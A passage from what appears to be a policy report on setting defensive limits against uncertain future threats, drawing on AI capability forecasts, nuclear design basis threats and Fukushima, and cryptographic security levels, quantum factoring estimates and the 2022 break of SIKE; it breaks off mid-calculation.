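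The evidence on average scores is reassuring. In one study, forecasts of combined scores on broad tests were accurate to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so the forecast covers a useful period, though 20 points is a wide error for a safety decision. Scores on individual tasks are much harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct in one step. One was GPT-3's performance on a set of mathematical word problems, and that step involved more than a tenfold increase in computing power.

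They also concede that, even if capabilities scale smoothly, someone outside the company may find a better way to use a model that is already public, by writing new software around it or prompting it differently. Every user could then gain an ability that the developer never tested, without any change to the model itself.

### The open-weight lag

A developer can monitor its model and cut off abusers only while the model stays on its own computers. Once another company releases a comparable model with open weights, anyone can download it, remove its refusals and run it unobserved. In the months before an open-weight model matches a frontier capability, the developer's safeguards partly protect the hospital.

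Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the gap at four to eight months. A planner might use a range of three to eight months, but the gap depends partly on companies' decisions, and a company can widen it by keeping its next model closed. An average across many skills is also a poor guide to how long intruders would wait for an open-weight model with a particular skill.

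A hospital that needs 18 months to prepare has to begin 10 to 15 months before a frontier model shows the dangerous skill. If the skill doubles every four months, the signpost should be set at about a sixth to a thirteenth of the dangerous level. At that stage the best models would still fail at most of the tasks the hospital is worried about, but its managers would already have to spend the money.

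### When a capability passes the signpost between two observations

One objection to signposts is that a capability may go from harmless to dangerous between reviews. Recent scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, suggest that this risk is real. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September with the foundation's standard test software. A planner who set signposts at 10 and 50 per cent and checked only in March and September would have found both passed at the second check.

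Part of the abruptness comes from the percentage scale. A score of 0.5 per cent means odds of about 1 to 200 on solving a puzzle. By July the odds were about 0.43 to 1, and by September they were 1.7 to 1. They doubled roughly every three weeks both before and after July. A planner who extended that trend in late July would have forecast about 65 per cent for 3 September, very close to the actual result.

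Three scores from different companies' models are weak evidence of a trend, and in March there was only one score to extrapolate from. Shah and colleagues warn that researchers tend to find the scale on which progress looks smooth only after they have seen a jump. Defenders also usually care about the success rate itself, since an intruder who succeeds half the time is dangerous whether or not that rate rose steadily.

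The odds help to show where a signpost should go. At that pace, a model goes from 10 to 50 per cent in about nine weeks, so it could be below 10 per cent at one quarterly review and above 50 per cent at the next. Going from 1 to 50 per cent takes about 19 weeks, so a signpost at 1 per cent would have given ten more weeks of warning, although a score that low is based on very few successes and will produce more false alarms. A planner can also hold a review whenever a major model comes out, instead of waiting for the next scheduled one.

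More frequent reviews would not have helped with the other result of 3 September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent that day with test software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models, but an attacker would use whichever software worked best. This is close to the weakness that Shah and colleagues concede, in which new software makes an existing model far more capable before anyone can observe the change. The planner can test models with the best software available and leave a margin for what others may find, but cannot set a signpost that would give advance warning of such a jump.

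None of these scores measures the ability to break into a hospital's computers, and a rapid gain on puzzles may be the kind of narrow surprise that Shah and colleagues can tolerate. But if intrusion skills rose at the same pace, a hospital could not choose, buy and install a new system in nine weeks, though it could turn on safeguards it had already installed and left off.

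## Design basis threats and site envelopes at nuclear plants

The hospital had to draw its own envelope and decide how much of it to cover, but for a nuclear power plant a public authority draws the envelope. It does so in a document called the design basis threat, which describes the strongest attacker the plant must be able to withstand. American plants have followed such a document since the late 1970s. Nuclear engineers also draw envelopes to cover the different reactors an owner might choose for a site, and natural hazards such as the tsunami that overwhelmed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011.

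### Who describes the attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) advises governments on how to write a design basis threat. Under its guidance, the intelligence services, police, armed forces and nuclear regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. They consider at least twenty attributes of each group, from its funding and weapons to its members' willingness to die. They may then drop groups that lack the ability to cause serious harm, or that have neither the motive nor the intention. But they should not drop a group because existing defences would stop it, since the plant's owner could later remove any defence that the official threat no longer called for.

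The authorities next combine the remaining groups into a few types, such as terrorists or criminals. According to the guide, each type should have a combination of attributes that one attacker could really have, not simply the most extreme attributes of different groups. (The hospital's planner similarly ruled out 1,000 of the most expensive agents.) The authorities then make policy adjustments. They usually assume a stronger attacker to allow for gaps in the intelligence, but may assume a weaker one after weighing costs against benefits. Finally, they adapt the description to the location and design of particular plants.

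The IAEA's model form has separate columns for armed and unarmed attackers. The authority enters the number of people, their weapons, explosives and tools, and whether an insider would only pass on information or join in the violence. In another part of the form, on computer skills, the authority records whether the attackers use standard software, malware or their own tools, whether they understand industrial control systems, and whether they can tamper with equipment before the plant receives it.

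In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the design basis threat. Section 73.1 of its regulations, which eCFR's *Purpose and scope* reproduces as it stood in July 2026, describes well-trained attackers willing to kill or be killed. They may come in one group or several, with silenced automatic weapons, hand-carried explosives, and active help from an insider. They may also use vehicle bombs on land or water. The NRC does not disclose the size of the force or the bombs to the public. For computer threats, the public text lists only "a cyber attack" and does not specify a level of skill.

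### How the edge moved after 2001

In the 1990s the official design basis threat was three attackers and one insider who supplied information but took no part in the assault, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It had changed little since the 1970s, when the conventional view was that the authorities would detect any conspiracy of more than a few people. Nineteen hijackers carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

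The NRC raised the number of attackers in April 2003. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines how it did so. The NRC's threat analysts chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells worldwide. They rejected an even larger number because a bigger group would be more likely to be detected before it could attack. A stronger form of this reasoning had kept the number at three. The analysts also judged that several cells like those of 2001 would not necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence officials had no information that contradicted these judgements, but they stressed how uncertain the size of a future attack was.

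In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to interested parties, including the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. They were still analysing intelligence when the comments arrived. The table follows each feature of the threat from that draft to the final decision, according to GAO.

| Feature | Industry's main objections | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
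|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | An increase, to within the range of most known cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely to be so large; some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | An increase, but only to the size that the industry proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | One would make existing shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first | A longer list than before, but without several weapons from the draft | Removed two more |
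| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but owners could reduce the likelihood by screening employees |
| Weight carried by each attacker | None reported | A limit based on the experience of security specialists | Lowered the limit |

The extra staff to guard against a violent insider would have cost $5 million a year at each of the country's 65 sites, or $325 million a year in total. The industry put its total spending on new security since 2001 at $1.2 billion. These were the industry's own estimates, but they show why owners cared so much about which threats they had to defend against.

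NRC officials told GAO that the changes to the draft came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO observed that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence itself had not changed. It concluded that the process created an appearance of influence, which is less than proof. Brian, in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, called the industry's influence inappropriate. (POGO, the Project on Government Oversight, is a watchdog group.)

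The commissioners' decision is easier to criticise. The analysts had good evidence for the two weapons the commissioners removed. People had hidden one in caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The memorandum recording the decision gave no reason for it. In their written votes, one commissioner described the weapons as typical of an enemy state. Another accepted that their use had become more likely but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A commissioner who voted to keep both weapons told GAO that he supported keeping one of them because plants could afford to defend against it.

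GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable to expect of private guards, but it wanted them to set criteria in advance. The NRC replied that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners' decisions and that the voting record already explained those decisions. It also said that it had consulted the industry during the analysis only because it wanted to act quickly after the attacks, and that it had since returned to its usual practice of consulting the industry after the analysis.

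The US Department of Energy, which has its own nuclear sites, used similar intelligence on the size of terrorist cells, but its design basis threat for comparable sites included weapons that the NRC left out. Two agencies can evidently set different limits on the threat from much the same evidence, so each limit is partly a choice about who should pay for which defenses.

GAO later recorded that the NRC had carried out all its recommendations. The threat analysts now give senior managers their initial assessment before another branch makes the first evaluation of the industry's comments. For the criteria, GAO cited a 2007 rule clarifying that the exemption for enemies of the state concerned attacks that typically only foreign militaries could carry out. The rule helps somewhat in classifying a weapon, but it doesn't specify how much a defence must cost before the NRC may call it unreasonable.

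### Testing a plant against the threat

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team plays the attackers and tries to reach a target set, the smallest group of equipment that an attacker would have to disable to cause a release of radiation. Both sides fire lasers instead of bullets. At the time of GAO's review, an inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days. The NRC had just begun inspecting each site once every three years instead of once every eight.

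GAO's staff watched one site perform poorly in three exercises. Some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in all three, and in two they reached their targets, although it was unclear whether the guards had already hit them. In those two exercises, guards left their outer positions once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, which left a breach in the perimeter uncovered. They had assumed that this number, which is secret, was the most that would attack, so any additional attacker could have entered behind them. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the site passed a second inspection.

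The exercises had artificial features that favoured the guards. Owners knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the attacks GAO saw began soon after the agreed period opened. During a safety check, one employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which equipment the attackers would target that evening. An exercise also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attackers, so the inner defences of a plant with a good outer defence might never be tested.

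The mock attackers could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat (DBT). A plant could therefore pass easily and still lose to a slightly stronger force. The NRC had recently approved exercises with stronger attackers, but only for owners who volunteered and whose guards had clearly won the first two mock attacks. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself against an attack was "essentially limited to how similar such an attack would be to the DBT."

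The NRC is now handing most of this testing to the owners. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners voted in April 2026 to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which owners will run their own while the NRC observes. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* describes the change as the product of 25 years' experience, and the agency expects security inspections to need about half the previous resources.

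Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, according to the Turkish news report *ABD’de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor* in Habertürk. The NRC replied that conflicts of interest would matter much less once the exercises were used for training rather than graded pass or fail. If an owner cannot fail the exercise, it has less reason to hide a weakness, but perhaps also less reason to spend $37 million fixing it.

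A broader revision may follow. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to reduce the regulatory burden on owners, where appropriate, while providing reasonable assurance of security. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the aim is simply to save owners money. This repeats the 2003 dispute, except that cost is now openly part of the argument.

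### Who is responsible for stronger attackers

A design basis threat excludes some attackers whom the authorities consider real. Under the IAEA's guide, each government should set a level of attacker capability above which the state, not the plant's owner, is mainly responsible for protection. The owner may still have to help, and the state's contingency plan has to cover the excluded attackers.

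American rules have limited the attacks that nuclear plant owners must defend against since 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. Owners do not have to defend against an "enemy of the United States". The NRC's updated design basis threat also excludes attacks from the air, though it covers attacks by land, by water and over the internet, as World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports. Al Qaeda had considered flying a plane into a nuclear plant near New York in 2001, but the plotters decided against it partly because they wrongly believed that the airspace was protected, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*.

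Plant owners have to limit the damage from an air attack but do not have to stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) describes a 2009 rule that required plans for fighting the resulting fires and procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats. This division of labour is sensible if the state does its part, but the exercises GAO reviewed did not directly test how the police or other outside agencies would respond.

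### Approving a site before choosing a reactor

The NRC also uses envelopes to approve sites before an owner has chosen a reactor. The owner compares several designs and lists the most demanding value of each parameter, such as the tallest building or the largest amount of waste heat. This list is called a plant parameter envelope. The NRC checks whether the site could safely hold a plant with all of those values and, if so, grants an early site permit.

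The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, built an envelope from four designs for small reactors for its Clinch River site near Oak Ridge. The main limits were 800 megawatts of heat from any one reactor, 2,420 megawatts of heat from the whole site, and 800 megawatts of electricity. The tallest structure could be about 160 feet high, and the deepest foundation about 140 feet deep. The NRC granted the permit in December 2019.

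TVA later chose a fifth design, the BWRX-300, and applied in May 2025 to build one. It produces about 870 megawatts of heat, nearly 9 per cent above the limit for a single reactor. Two would produce 1,740 megawatts, well within the limit for the site, but three would produce 2,610 and exceed it. The permit remains valid if a reactor exceeds a limit, but the owner has to identify each value exceeded and repeat the affected analyses to show that the site is still suitable or that a variance is justified. For example, more heat from one reactor generally means more radioactive material in its core, so the owner would have to reassess the doses that people nearby could receive in an accident. The owner could keep the analyses that depend only on the total heat from the site.

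The envelope describes a composite plant that nobody intends to build, with the height of one design and the heat output of another. The IAEA tells governments not to combine extremes in this way when they describe attackers. Doing so for a site does little harm, because the NRC is only assessing whether the site is suitable for such a plant, and approval of the composite covers every plant within the envelope as long as the effects grow with each parameter. But an owner required to defend a plant against a composite attacker would have to pay to build those defences.

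### The tsunami at Fukushima

When engineers planned Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s, they assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on waves that had reached a nearby port after the 1960 Chile earthquake. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres over the site.

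TEPCO had received warnings. In 2002 a government panel concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied that conclusion to Fukushima and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres. Geologists had also found sand left far inland by a tsunami in the year 869, and calculations based on that event gave about 9 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions behind these results and asked a professional engineering society to study the matter. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

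Each of the owner's revisions had made the official number look more careful, but the new evidence concerned a different source of earthquakes that the number did not account for. Adding a 50 per cent margin to 6.1 metres would have given about 9 metres and still left the plant exposed.

The damage increased in steps with the height of the water. The seawater pumps stood near the shore, and a wave slightly higher than 6 metres would have disabled them. The buildings of the four oldest reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, with much of their emergency electrical equipment in basements. A 9-metre wave would have left that equipment dry, but the water rose well above 10 metres and flooded generators, switchboards and batteries together, and three reactors melted down. Engineers call it a cliff-edge effect when a small change in conditions abruptly puts a plant in a much worse state.

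The backup systems at Fukushima were supposed to fail independently, but they were in the same basement. One air-cooled generator, on higher ground at the sixth reactor, kept running and saved two reactors.

The Onagawa plant, closer to the earthquake's centre, had also begun with an assumed tsunami of about 3 metres, but its owner built it on ground 14.8 metres high, a far larger margin than that assumption could justify. In the earthquake, the land sank by about a metre and the water rose to about 13 metres. The extra height protected the plant, and its reactors shut down safely.

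Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable for the Fukushima disaster, because a wall designed for the tsunami in the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the real one, which was much larger in extent and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the owner could also have made the buildings watertight. His point matters for any planner who is unsure where the design limit should be, since watertight rooms protect a generator whatever direction the water comes from.

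### Preparing for events beyond the design basis

Regulators responded partly by moving the limits of the site envelope and partly by requiring protection beyond them. In the European Union's stress tests of 2011 and 2012, plant owners assumed increasingly severe floods and earthquakes, identified any "cliff edge" where a slightly worse event would do far more harm, and considered how the plant could withstand more before reaching it. The hospital does much the same when it looks for the attack at which its recovery plan fails.

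In March 2012 the NRC ordered American plant owners to prepare for a loss of all normal and emergency power, whatever the cause. Plants must first use installed equipment, such as batteries, then connect portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally bring in more equipment from elsewhere. Owners generally keep one more set of portable equipment than they have reactors. The industry also opened two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to deliver supplies within 24 hours.

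The NRC also had owners recalculate the floods and earthquakes that their sites might face. A draft rule would have required plants' emergency measures to withstand floods and earthquakes of the recalculated size. In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement, leaving the NRC to deal with the new figures plant by plant. American plants gained a defence against unexpected events, but portable pumps are useful only if they survive the event themselves, so someone still has to estimate how high a flood could reach when deciding where to store them.

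### What carries over to AI

Attackers, unlike tsunamis, look for weak points, but the nuclear record still offers several practices that AI developers and governments could copy. The people who assess the threat should finish before anyone asks what the defence will cost. Anyone who then lowers the limit of what the defences must withstand should give a reason and name the party responsible for threats beyond it. Some tests should exceed that limit, so that defenders cannot relax after counting the expected number of attackers. AI developers have already begun to sort potential model thieves into classes, much as the IAEA's form does.

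The nuclear threat is easier to describe than AI capabilities because its main parameters change slowly and leave physical evidence. Analysts could count the members of known terrorist cells, measure past bombs and examine captured weapons. One weapon they considered had been in common terrorist use since the 1970s. The NRC reviewed the threat twice a year, but by 2006 it had revised its design basis threat only twice since the 1970s, both times after attacks or intrusions had shown it to be out of date. The IAEA suggests reviews every 12 to 18 months. An AI capability that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in 18 months, so a design basis threat for AI reviewed at that interval would need either a very large margin or a way to update it between reviews.

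The hospital would also find it harder to rely on the state to stop the strongest attackers. A nuclear plant's barriers can delay intruders until help arrives, but an intruder within the hospital's envelope can lock the files within ten minutes, before any police force or government cyber team could stop it. The state could still pay for automatic disconnection in advance or help with recovery, but it would have to do so before anyone knew whether a particular attack exceeded the hospital's limit.

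A nuclear plant is also fixed, whereas an AI system changes when its developer trains it further or a user connects it to new tools. The plant parameter envelope may be the better precedent, since it bounds something the owner controls. A regulator could approve a data centre or a deployment for any model within stated limits on computing power, tools and access, and require new analysis when a model exceeds any of them. A reactor's heat output indicates reasonably well what material is in its core, but training compute is a poor guide to whether a model has a particular dangerous skill. The envelope would therefore also have to include test results, which the developer cannot know before training the model.

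Measures like the portable pumps may carry over best where harm builds slowly and people can reverse it. Offline backups and paper procedures would help the hospital's wards whether a person, an AI agent or a faulty update caused the disruption. They would not help once an intruder had copied the records or someone had published a model's weights.

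## Cryptographic security levels set without forecasting the codebreaker

Cryptographers often describe an attacker with a single number, the number of operations the attacker can carry out, whereas the IAEA's form for describing someone who might attack a nuclear plant has many entries. They choose keys that would take vastly more operations to find, so they don't have to know who the attacker is or how fast computers will be in ten years. This works very well until someone finds a way to recover the key in far fewer operations.

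### How wide the margin is

Suppose the hospital encrypts its backups with AES, the US government's standard cipher, and a 128-bit key. The key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. No published attack on AES is much faster than trying keys one by one. At *r* keys a second, trying them all takes

*T = 2¹²⁸ / r*.

An attacker with a billion computers, each testing a billion keys a second, has an *r* of 10¹⁸ and needs about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. The average search takes half as long. An attacker a thousand times faster needs about 11 billion years, not much less than the age of the universe. A thousand is roughly 2¹⁰, so the extra speed offsets only ten of the 128 bits. The same billion computers would try every key of DES, an older American standard with 56-bit keys, in less than a tenth of a second.

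This margin takes the defender little extra work, whereas the river town had to find £4 million for one more metre of wall. With a 256-bit key, AES scrambles the data in 14 rounds instead of 10, which is about 40 per cent more work for the hospital and 2¹²⁸ times more for the attacker.

Steady growth would still use up the margin eventually, because each doubling of the attacker's speed cancels one bit. The attacker with a billion computers would have to become about 11 trillion times faster, which is 43 doublings, to search all the 128-bit keys in a year. That would take 87 years with a doubling every two years, or ten and a half years at the faster of METR's rates for AI time horizons. Computing hardware has never improved at close to the faster rate, and a 256-bit key adds another 128 doublings.

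A key's security level always depends on the best known attack, so key length is a poor guide to strength when an attack better than guessing exists. RSA, which many systems use to agree on keys and sign documents, relies on a large public number whose two prime factors are secret. Attackers try to factor this number instead of guessing the key. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an overview from November, estimates that the best ordinary attack on a 2,048-bit RSA key takes about 2¹¹² operations.

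### A range of quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which can solve some problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer, could factor large numbers efficiently. Nobody has yet built one large enough to threaten RSA. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements, it had to decide how strong they should be against a machine that did not exist.

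NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* explains that nobody could predict whether researchers would discover new quantum algorithms, or how costly, fast and large future quantum computers would be. NIST therefore avoided defining security levels as precise numbers of bits. It set five broad categories, each tied to a familiar task, and required any attack on a new scheme to be at least as hard as the task for its category.

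The table gives NIST's estimates of the work, measured in gates, which are elementary logical steps. It gives no quantum figures for the two categories based on hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint.

| Category | The attack must be at least as hard as | Ordinary gates | Quantum gates, MAXDEPTH 2⁴⁰ | Quantum gates, MAXDEPTH 2⁶⁴ | Quantum gates, MAXDEPTH 2⁹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
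| 1 | Finding an AES-128 key | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁶ | 2⁷⁴ |
| 2 | Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit fingerprint | 2¹⁴⁶ | – | – | – |
| 3 | Finding an AES-192 key | 2²⁰⁷ | 2¹⁹³ | 2¹⁶⁹ | 2¹³⁷ |
| 4 | Finding two inputs with the same 384-bit fingerprint | 2²¹⁰ | – | – | – |
| 5 | Finding an AES-256 key | 2²⁷² | 2²⁵⁸ | 2²³⁴ | 2²⁰² |

MAXDEPTH is the largest number of gates that a quantum computer can run one after another. It matters because of Grover's algorithm, which finds one key among *N* in about √*N* steps. That would cut a search of 2¹²⁸ keys to 2⁶⁴ steps, but the steps have to run in sequence. If no machine can manage more than *D* steps in a row, the attacker has to divide the keys among *M* machines, each of which needs √(*N/M*) steps. Setting that equal to *D* gives *M = N/D²*, so the total work is

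*M × D = N / D*.

The attack takes more total work when each machine is limited to a shorter run. Counting the gates within each step raises the numerator for AES-128 from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁷⁰, and dividing by MAXDEPTH gives the figures in the table.

NIST suggested three plausible values for MAXDEPTH without choosing between them. The lowest, 2⁴⁰, is about what the quantum computers then on the drawing board could run in a year. Ordinary computers can run about 2⁶⁴ gates in sequence in a decade. The highest, 2⁹⁶, is what qubits the size of atoms, exchanging signals at the speed of light, could run in a thousand years. This upper edge comes from physics, like the one dam engineers hoped to find for rainfall, and it is so generous that a mistake in it would hardly matter. (NIST warns that its formula may make AES look weaker than it is when MAXDEPTH is very large.)

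The computation needed to attack AES-128 changes by a factor of 2⁵⁶ between the two ends of the depth range. A designer can still show that a new scheme belongs in category 1 by comparing it with AES-128 at each depth, without knowing which depth is realistic. The category does not guarantee that AES-128 will remain secure, but NIST can move everyone to a higher category if AES-128 ever looks weak.

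Attacks are harder to compare when they need little of one resource but a lot of another. In *Update on category 1 security*, a message to cryptographers, NIST was open to accepting an attack that used fewer than 2¹⁴³ gates if, for example, it also needed more than 2¹⁰⁰ bits of memory. This problem arose with Kyber, the scheme NIST chose for agreeing on keys. *Parameter selection for the selected algorithms* calls the smallest version "a very close call" on gates alone, though attacks on it need huge amounts of memory. NIST kept that version but recommended the category 3 version as the default, so most users do not depend on how memory is weighed against gates.

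### The shrinking machine that could break RSA

A quantum computer gains much more against RSA than against AES. The latest estimate from Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, is that factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about 6.5 billion (2³³) of the most resource-intensive type of gate, which is below even NIST's lowest MAXDEPTH. The difficulty of building the machine is what protects RSA. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine hundreds or thousands of them into each reliable logical qubit.

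*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that factoring one such integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimate to under one million. Both estimates assume the same hardware, a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, with one error per 1,000 operations. The whole reduction came from better methods. Approximate arithmetic cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400, and a denser way of storing idle logical qubits cut the physical qubits needed for each from 1,352 to 430. The new design also runs for about five days instead of eight hours, so the number of qubits multiplied by the running time fell by only about a third.

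A warning threshold set in 2019 at some fraction of 20 million qubits would have been out of date by 2025. The number of qubits needed to break the encryption had halved roughly every 17 months, while engineers were also building bigger machines.

Gidney saw no way to achieve another tenfold reduction without changing the hardware assumptions. In 2026 several teams changed those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses error-correcting codes that pack more logical qubits into the same hardware. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses cat qubits and, in its main estimate, treats them as subject to only one of the two usual kinds of error.

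| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | 139,000 | a week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, slower version | under 100,000 | a month |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | about 23,000 | 3.14 days |

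The 2026 figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that Pinnacle needs each qubit to connect to ten others, which is harder than anything engineers have demonstrated on superconducting chips, and that nobody has an efficient way to decode its errors. Hardware that uses atoms as qubits may be closer to what is needed. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) notes that experimenters have already trapped more than 6,000 atoms in an array, although they have computed with only hundreds. Its figure of 10,000 qubits is for breaking cryptography of practical size in general, not RSA-2048 in particular.

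Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve cryptography, which is also widely used, before they break RSA. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues estimated that fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could break the 256-bit version in minutes. They withheld the circuits and published a mathematical proof that they had them. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, another construction that needed comparable resources for its main step was published openly in June, so withholding the circuits gained defenders about three months.

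### Mosca's inequality

The hospital can decide a good deal without knowing when the machine will arrive. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, so a secret is at risk long before anyone can break the encryption. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to three periods. Let *x* be how long the data must stay secret, *y* how long migration to new encryption will take, and *z* how long it will be until a codebreaking machine exists. Migration is already late if

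*x + y > z*.

For a low value of *z*, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings from Microsoft and other companies that such a machine could appear within five years. For a high value, MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* reports that the US Office of Management and Budget expects current encryption could become vulnerable within the next decade. Both timelines are uncertain, and the machine could take longer than ten years.

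MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's finding that earlier cryptographic migrations took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use. The first post-quantum standards came out in August 2024, so if the hospital took only 10 years, it would finish in 2034, about eight years from late 2026. The secrecy periods in the table are invented.

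| What the hospital protects | *x* | *x + y* | Machine in 5 years | Machine in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 30 years | 38 years | 33 years late | 28 years late |
| Contract bids | 5 years | 13 years | 8 years late | 3 years late |
| Staff rotas | 1 year | 9 years | 4 years late | 1 year to spare |
| Digital signatures | 0 | 8 years | 3 years late | 2 years to spare |

For patient records, both dates lead to the same decision, because finishing the migration a year sooner protects one more year of new records. Nothing can protect records that an eavesdropper has already copied. The forecast matters for rotas, where the hospital has little to lose, and for signatures. Signatures have no secrecy period to add, because an attacker cannot forge one until the machine exists.

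### Government deadlines

Governments have mostly used this reasoning to set deadlines, with key agreement due to change before signatures. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, gives American agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures. NIST plans to discourage RSA and similar algorithms after 2030 and forbid them in federal systems after 2035. Australia aims to finish its transition by 2030, and Canada has milestones in 2031 and 2035, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare are aiming for 2029.

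A 2022 US memorandum had set 2035 as the general goal, so the deadline for priority systems is now four or five years earlier. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer at the US Department of Energy, still called 2031 "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. If a codebreaking quantum computer arrives in five years, she is right about any information that must stay secret beyond 2031.

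Gidney supported the 2030 and 2035 dates in NIST's earlier draft, although he did not expect a large enough machine by 2030. He did so because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

### How SIKE failed

SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition, let two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. It used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each computer started from the same public curve, followed a secret chain of maps, and published the curve where the chain ended. Each also published where its chain had sent certain points of the starting curve, so that both could arrive at the same key.

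According to Castryck and Decru (2023), *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, cryptographers had believed that the best general attacks on the underlying scheme, SIDH, introduced in 2011, took about *p*^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer and *p*^(1/6) on a quantum one. Here *p* is a prime number that sets the scheme's size. In the smallest version, meant for NIST's category 1, *p* is about 2⁴³⁴, so an ordinary attack would take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. The attacker with a billion computers, running 10¹⁸ steps a second, would need more than ten million years. The largest version, with *p* at about 2⁷⁵¹, should have taken 2⁷⁹ times longer.

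On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a fourth round of evaluation. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted a program that broke the smallest version in about 62 minutes on one core of an ordinary processor. Breaking the largest version took 20 hours and 37 minutes, about 20 times as long, although its extra size was supposed to make the attack 2⁷⁹ times harder.

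Castryck and Decru exploited the extra points that each side published, using a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The attacker guesses a short piece of the secret chain and uses the published points to build a new chain that passes through more complicated surfaces. The last surface splits into two curves if the guess is right, and almost never does if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore confirm each piece before guessing the next.

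In the smallest version, the secret is a number with 137 digits in base three. An attacker who had to guess it whole would face 3¹³⁷ possibilities. Recovering two digits at a time means nine options for each pair and about four and a half tries on average, so the whole secret takes roughly

*4.5 × 137 / 2 ≈ 300*

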